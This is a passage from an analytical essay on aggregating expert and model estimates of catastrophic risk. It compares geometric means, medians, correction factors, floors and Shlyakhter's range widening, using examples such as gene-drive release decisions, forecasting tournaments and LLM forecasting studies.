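The best-known evidence for the geometric mean comes from geopolitical forecasting. In 2014, Ville Satopää and colleagues compared pooling rules on 69 questions answered by about 1,300 forecasters. The geometric mean of odds beat both the arithmetic mean and the median. It did better still after "extremizing", which raises the pooled odds to a power greater than 1, pushing the forecast away from 50%. Extremizing makes sense if each forecaster has a different part of the evidence and is therefore too cautious. It is dangerous for small risks because a power of 1.5 turns a pooled estimate of 1% into 0.1%, the gene drive's action threshold.

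On 847 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, with recent forecasts weighted more heavily, the geometric mean of odds had a Brier score of 0.116, compared with 0.121 for the median and 0.122 for the arithmetic mean. Recent tests on language models give a less clear picture:

- *AIA Forecaster* (2025) combined ten forecasts per question and found almost no difference between the arithmetic mean (0.1140), the median (0.1138) and a mean that dropped the highest and lowest forecasts (0.1142).
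- Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, combined 15 models on 94 questions that resolved after their training data ended. The arithmetic mean scored 0.313 and the median 0.343, and the geometric mean was worse than either.
- Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, tested 1,121 pairs of models on ForecastBench, a collection of forecasting questions, to see how often a pair could match a stronger third model. The arithmetic mean succeeded for 6.2% of pairs, the geometric mean of odds for 4.6% and the harmonic mean for 4.1%.

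Always answering 50% would have scored 0.25 on Douven's questions, better than any of these simple averages. The models were very overconfident, so the arithmetic mean probably did best of the averages because it pulled their forecasts towards 50%. This result is not a reason to prefer the arithmetic mean for well-informed forecasters.

The choice of weights mattered more than the type of average. Weights learned from earlier questions raised the success rate of Peng and colleagues' arithmetic pools from 6.2% to 28%. In Douven's test, a simple weighted formula scored 0.241. It gave the most weight to models whose errors differed from the other models' errors, and a model's accuracy hardly affected its weight. Nobody can learn such weights for catastrophes, because there are no resolved questions to learn from.

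These tests provide little evidence about tiny probabilities, because most of the questions were about events that could easily go either way and the Brier score barely distinguishes 1% from 0.01%. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes a failure that would matter more for rare events. The system runs a model several times and records 50% whenever a run crashes. If four runs return 95% and one crashes, the arithmetic mean drops by 9 percentage points, while the probability obtained by averaging log-odds drops by only 4. If the four runs had returned 1 in a million, the crash would have raised the arithmetic mean to 10% and the log-odds average to about 1 in 63,000, but left the median at 1 in a million.

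### Averages and heavy tails

Averaging log estimates reduces error because independent errors partly cancel. If the errors are normal with standard deviation σ, the average of N log estimates has a standard deviation of σ/√N. Averaging does not reduce the spread if the errors follow a Cauchy distribution, which is the Student-t distribution with one degree of freedom.

The proof uses the characteristic function of a distribution, which is the average of e^(itx) over its values x. The characteristic function of a sum of independent draws is the product of the individual ones. For a Cauchy distribution with scale s it is e^(−s|t|), so the function for the average of N draws is

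[e^(−s|t|/N)]^N = e^(−s|t|)

The average of a thousand independent Cauchy errors has the same distribution as a single error, so averaging them does not improve reliability. The largest of N errors is typically about N times the size of an ordinary one, so it remains substantial after division by N. If the tails are even heavier, the average is less reliable than a single error.

The median does not have this problem, because it is far off only when a majority of the draws are far off in the same direction. The next table gives the chance that five laboratories wrongly release a gene drive whose true risk is 1%, when the threshold is 0.1%. All three error distributions have the same interquartile range as a normal distribution with σ = 1.

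| Log errors | Lowest of five decides | Geometric mean decides | Median decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 58% | 1.3% | 3.1% |
| Student-t, ν = 3 | 61% | 5.3% | 3.7% |
| Cauchy | 65% | 19% | 5.0% |

The geometric mean is the better rule when errors are normal, but the median is better when ν = 3. With Cauchy errors, the chance of a wrong release under the geometric mean is 19% no matter how many laboratories take part. Under the median, it falls to about 1 in 5,000 with 25 laboratories.

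Real errors may not be quite that bad. The fattest tail that Bailey found in scientific measurements had a ν of 1.6, although he measured errors relative to stated uncertainties, not in orders of magnitude. With that ν, the typical error of an average shrinks as N^(−0.375) instead of N^(−0.5), so averaging a hundred estimates reduces it by a factor of about 6 instead of 10. The median is only slightly less accurate than the mean when errors are normal and much more accurate when they are heavy-tailed, so it is the safer default for a group that does not know how heavy the tails of its errors are.

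Neither rule removes an error that all the estimates share. If the log errors are normal with σ = 1 and a correlation of 0.5, the geometric mean of five estimates leads to a wrong release 9.8% of the time, compared with 1.3% when the errors are independent. At that correlation, adding laboratories cannot bring the rate below 7.9%.

### When the other estimates are hidden

Pooling requires actors to exchange estimates. Bostrom and colleagues note that potential actors may not be able to identify one another, and that sharing information can itself be the dangerous act. In one of their examples, scientists who have accidentally created an airborne form of HIV must decide whether to tell anyone.

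An actor in this position can still allow for the others by assuming its own estimate is the lowest. Suppose the actor has a flat prior on the logarithm of the risk, and log errors are normal with standard deviation σ. The actor's log estimate is then the log of the true risk plus σz, where z is the lowest of five standard normal draws if there are five estimates. The average value of z is −1.16, so the actor should raise its log estimate by 1.16σ. If σ is one order of magnitude, this means multiplying the estimate by about 15.

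The laboratory that estimated the gene drive's risk at 0.01% would then raise its estimate to 0.15%, above the threshold of 0.1%, and decide against a release. If it knew that the other four had compared their own estimates with the threshold and decided against a release, it should raise its estimate further, to about 0.6%, because their estimates must then be above 0.1% and not just above its own.

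A factor of 15 corrects the centre of the belief. The decision depends on its average, which is about 60 times the original estimate.

The appropriate factor depends on the spread, the number of actors and the tail. This table gives the correction to the centre, with the Student-t errors scaled as before:

| Number of actors | Normal, σ = 0.42 | Normal, σ = 1 | Normal, σ = 2 | Student-t, ν = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
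| 2 | 1.7 | 3.7 | 13 | 5.4 |
| 5 | 3.1 | 15 | 210 | 36 |
| 20 | 6.1 | 74 | 5,400 | 1,000 |

No actor knows which column of the table applies. Five actors would need a factor of 3 if their estimates had the reactor study's spread of 0.42, and a factor of 95 if they had the forecasting tournament's spread of 1.7. Shared errors reduce the factor. For five actors with σ = 1, it drops from 15 to 2.3 if their errors have a correlation of 0.9.

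The number of actors is uncertain too, even in auctions. According to *A Model for the Distribution of the Number of Bids*, some US offshore oil leases attract more than a dozen bids and many attract none. Oil companies can check their corrections against auction results, but someone estimating the risk of a catastrophe has no similar feedback. Capen told AAPG Explorer that his team trusted its lognormal model because it gave reasonable forecasts of how many leases the company would win and how much it would spend.

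Multiplying an estimate by a fixed factor is also only an approximation. In *Bidding in Auctions with Multiplicative Lognormal Errors*, Engelbrecht-Wiggans uses an offshore lease sale to show that when every bidder offers a fixed fraction of its estimate, the bids can be far from equilibrium, where no bidder could gain by bidding differently.

A factor that is too large blocks useful projects. The next table assumes normal errors with σ = 1 and compares a gene drive with a true risk of 1% to a safe one with a true risk of 0.01%. In the first five rows, each of five laboratories multiplies its own estimate by the factor and releases the gene drive if the result is below 0.1%. In the last two rows, the laboratories pool their estimates.

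| Rule | Dangerous project goes ahead | Safe project goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 58% | 99.99% |
| Factor of 3.1 | 30% | 99.7% |
| Factor of 15 | 7% | 94% |
| Factor of 60 | 1.3% | 71% |
| Factor of 210 | 0.2% | 39% |
| Median of the five | 3.1% | 97% |
| Geometric mean of the five | 1.3% | 99% |

A laboratory that believed the spread was 2 when it was 1 would use a factor of 210, and the safe project would usually not happen. A mistake about the number of actors can also block a safe project. If only one laboratory could release the gene drive and it still used a factor of 15, the safe project would go ahead 43% of the time instead of 84%. Both forms of pooling stop more dangerous projects and allow more safe ones than a factor of 15 does, so an actor who can safely consult the others should do so before using a private correction.

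### Floors

Another approach is to reject any estimate below some minimum. The natural minimum is the chance that the argument behind the estimate is flawed, multiplied by the chance of catastrophe if it is. Ord and colleagues use illustrative figures of one in a thousand for each, which gives a minimum of one in a million.

For an actor deciding alone, a floor of this kind never changes the decision if it is below the action threshold, and always forbids going ahead if it is above. Suppose the argument for a gene drive's safety has a 10% chance of being flawed. If a flaw would mean a 2% chance of catastrophe, the floor is 0.2%, which is above the threshold, so the release is forbidden whatever the laboratory finds. If a flaw would mean a 0.5% chance, the floor is 0.05%, which is below the threshold, so it has no effect. Nobody has good enough evidence to choose between 2% and 0.5%, so someone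 who already wants a particular verdict can pick the number that produces it.

Floors are more useful when applied before pooling, because they limit how far one estimate can lower the geometric mean. With a floor of 1 in a million, the geometric mean in the opening example rises from 0.01% to 0.16%, and the release does not happen. The result still depends on the choice of floor. With a floor of 1 in a billion, the geometric mean is 0.04% and the release goes ahead.

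An actor who thinks a floor is too high can try to lower it with a second argument. The floor then becomes

P(¬A₁) × P(¬A₂ | ¬A₁) × P(X | ¬A₁, ¬A₂)

where A₁ and A₂ stand for the two arguments being sound and X for the catastrophe. If the arguments are independent and each of the three factors is one in a thousand, the floor drops from 1 in a million to 1 in a billion. If the second argument is flawed half the time when the first is, the floor only halves.

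Ord and colleagues recommend several ways to find flaws in a risk estimate. Other people can repeat the calculation independently. One team can try to show that the project is dangerous while another assesses it objectively, and the two can take turns criticising each other's work. If the model also predicts smaller, more common accidents, analysts can compare those predictions with the record, much as Feynman used near misses to judge the Shuttle's risk.

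A single floor for every hazard would also discard good estimates, such as astronomers' very low figures for well-observed asteroids. The floor therefore has to depend on the kind of argument and that kind of argument's track record, so setting it requires the judgement that a fixed rule was meant to avoid.

### Widening ranges from past errors

Shlyakhter proposed using past errors to set a safety factor for new estimates. The analyst finds the value of u, the measure of overconfidence, that best fits earlier estimates of a similar kind, and widens new ranges to match. For a normal distribution, a 95% range extends 1.96 standard deviations either side of the estimate. The widened range extends 3.8 standard deviations with u = 1, which fits physical measurements, and about 8 with u = 3, which fits forecasts of population and energy.

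If the reactor study's factor of 5 was a 90% range, the correction for physical measurements (u = 1) widens it to a factor of about 19, and the correction for forecasts (u = 3) widens it to a factor of about 440. The core-melt rate later turned out to be roughly 4 to 10 times the study's estimate, so the correction for physical measurements would have been enough, and the correction for forecasts would have made the range too wide to be much use.

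Widening an uncertainty range raises its average without moving its centre. If a laboratory estimates a risk at 0.01% with the reactor study's uncertainty, the average is 0.016%. Widening the range with u = 1 raises the average to roughly 0.15%, which is above a 0.1% threshold for stopping a release. Most of that increase comes from the small chance that the true risk is hundreds or thousands of times higher than the estimate, a range where Shlyakhter's data provide little evidence.

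Some of his evidence suggests that the factors carry over between fields. Lawyers asked for about 200 measurements of soil radioactivity around a former uranium plant at Fernald, Ohio, to be repeated, and the errors followed much the same pattern as those in nuclear physics. He also calculated the cancer risk to children from swallowing soil containing benzene. Using cautious values for every input gave about 9 in a billion, close to the upper limit he got by widening the uncertainty with u = 1. He called the agreement a coincidence and warned that the usual practice of multiplying cautious values may not be cautious in other cases.

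Shlyakhter acknowledged that analysts usually have records that are only partly relevant, and that a default factor ignores what is special about a particular study. He wanted analysts to state the factor openly and apply it only after working out the uncertainty in the ordinary way, so that anyone who disagreed could remove it. Where possible, he preferred that the experts include it themselves. If the experts widened their ranges and a decision-maker widened them again without knowing this, the risk would be exaggerated.
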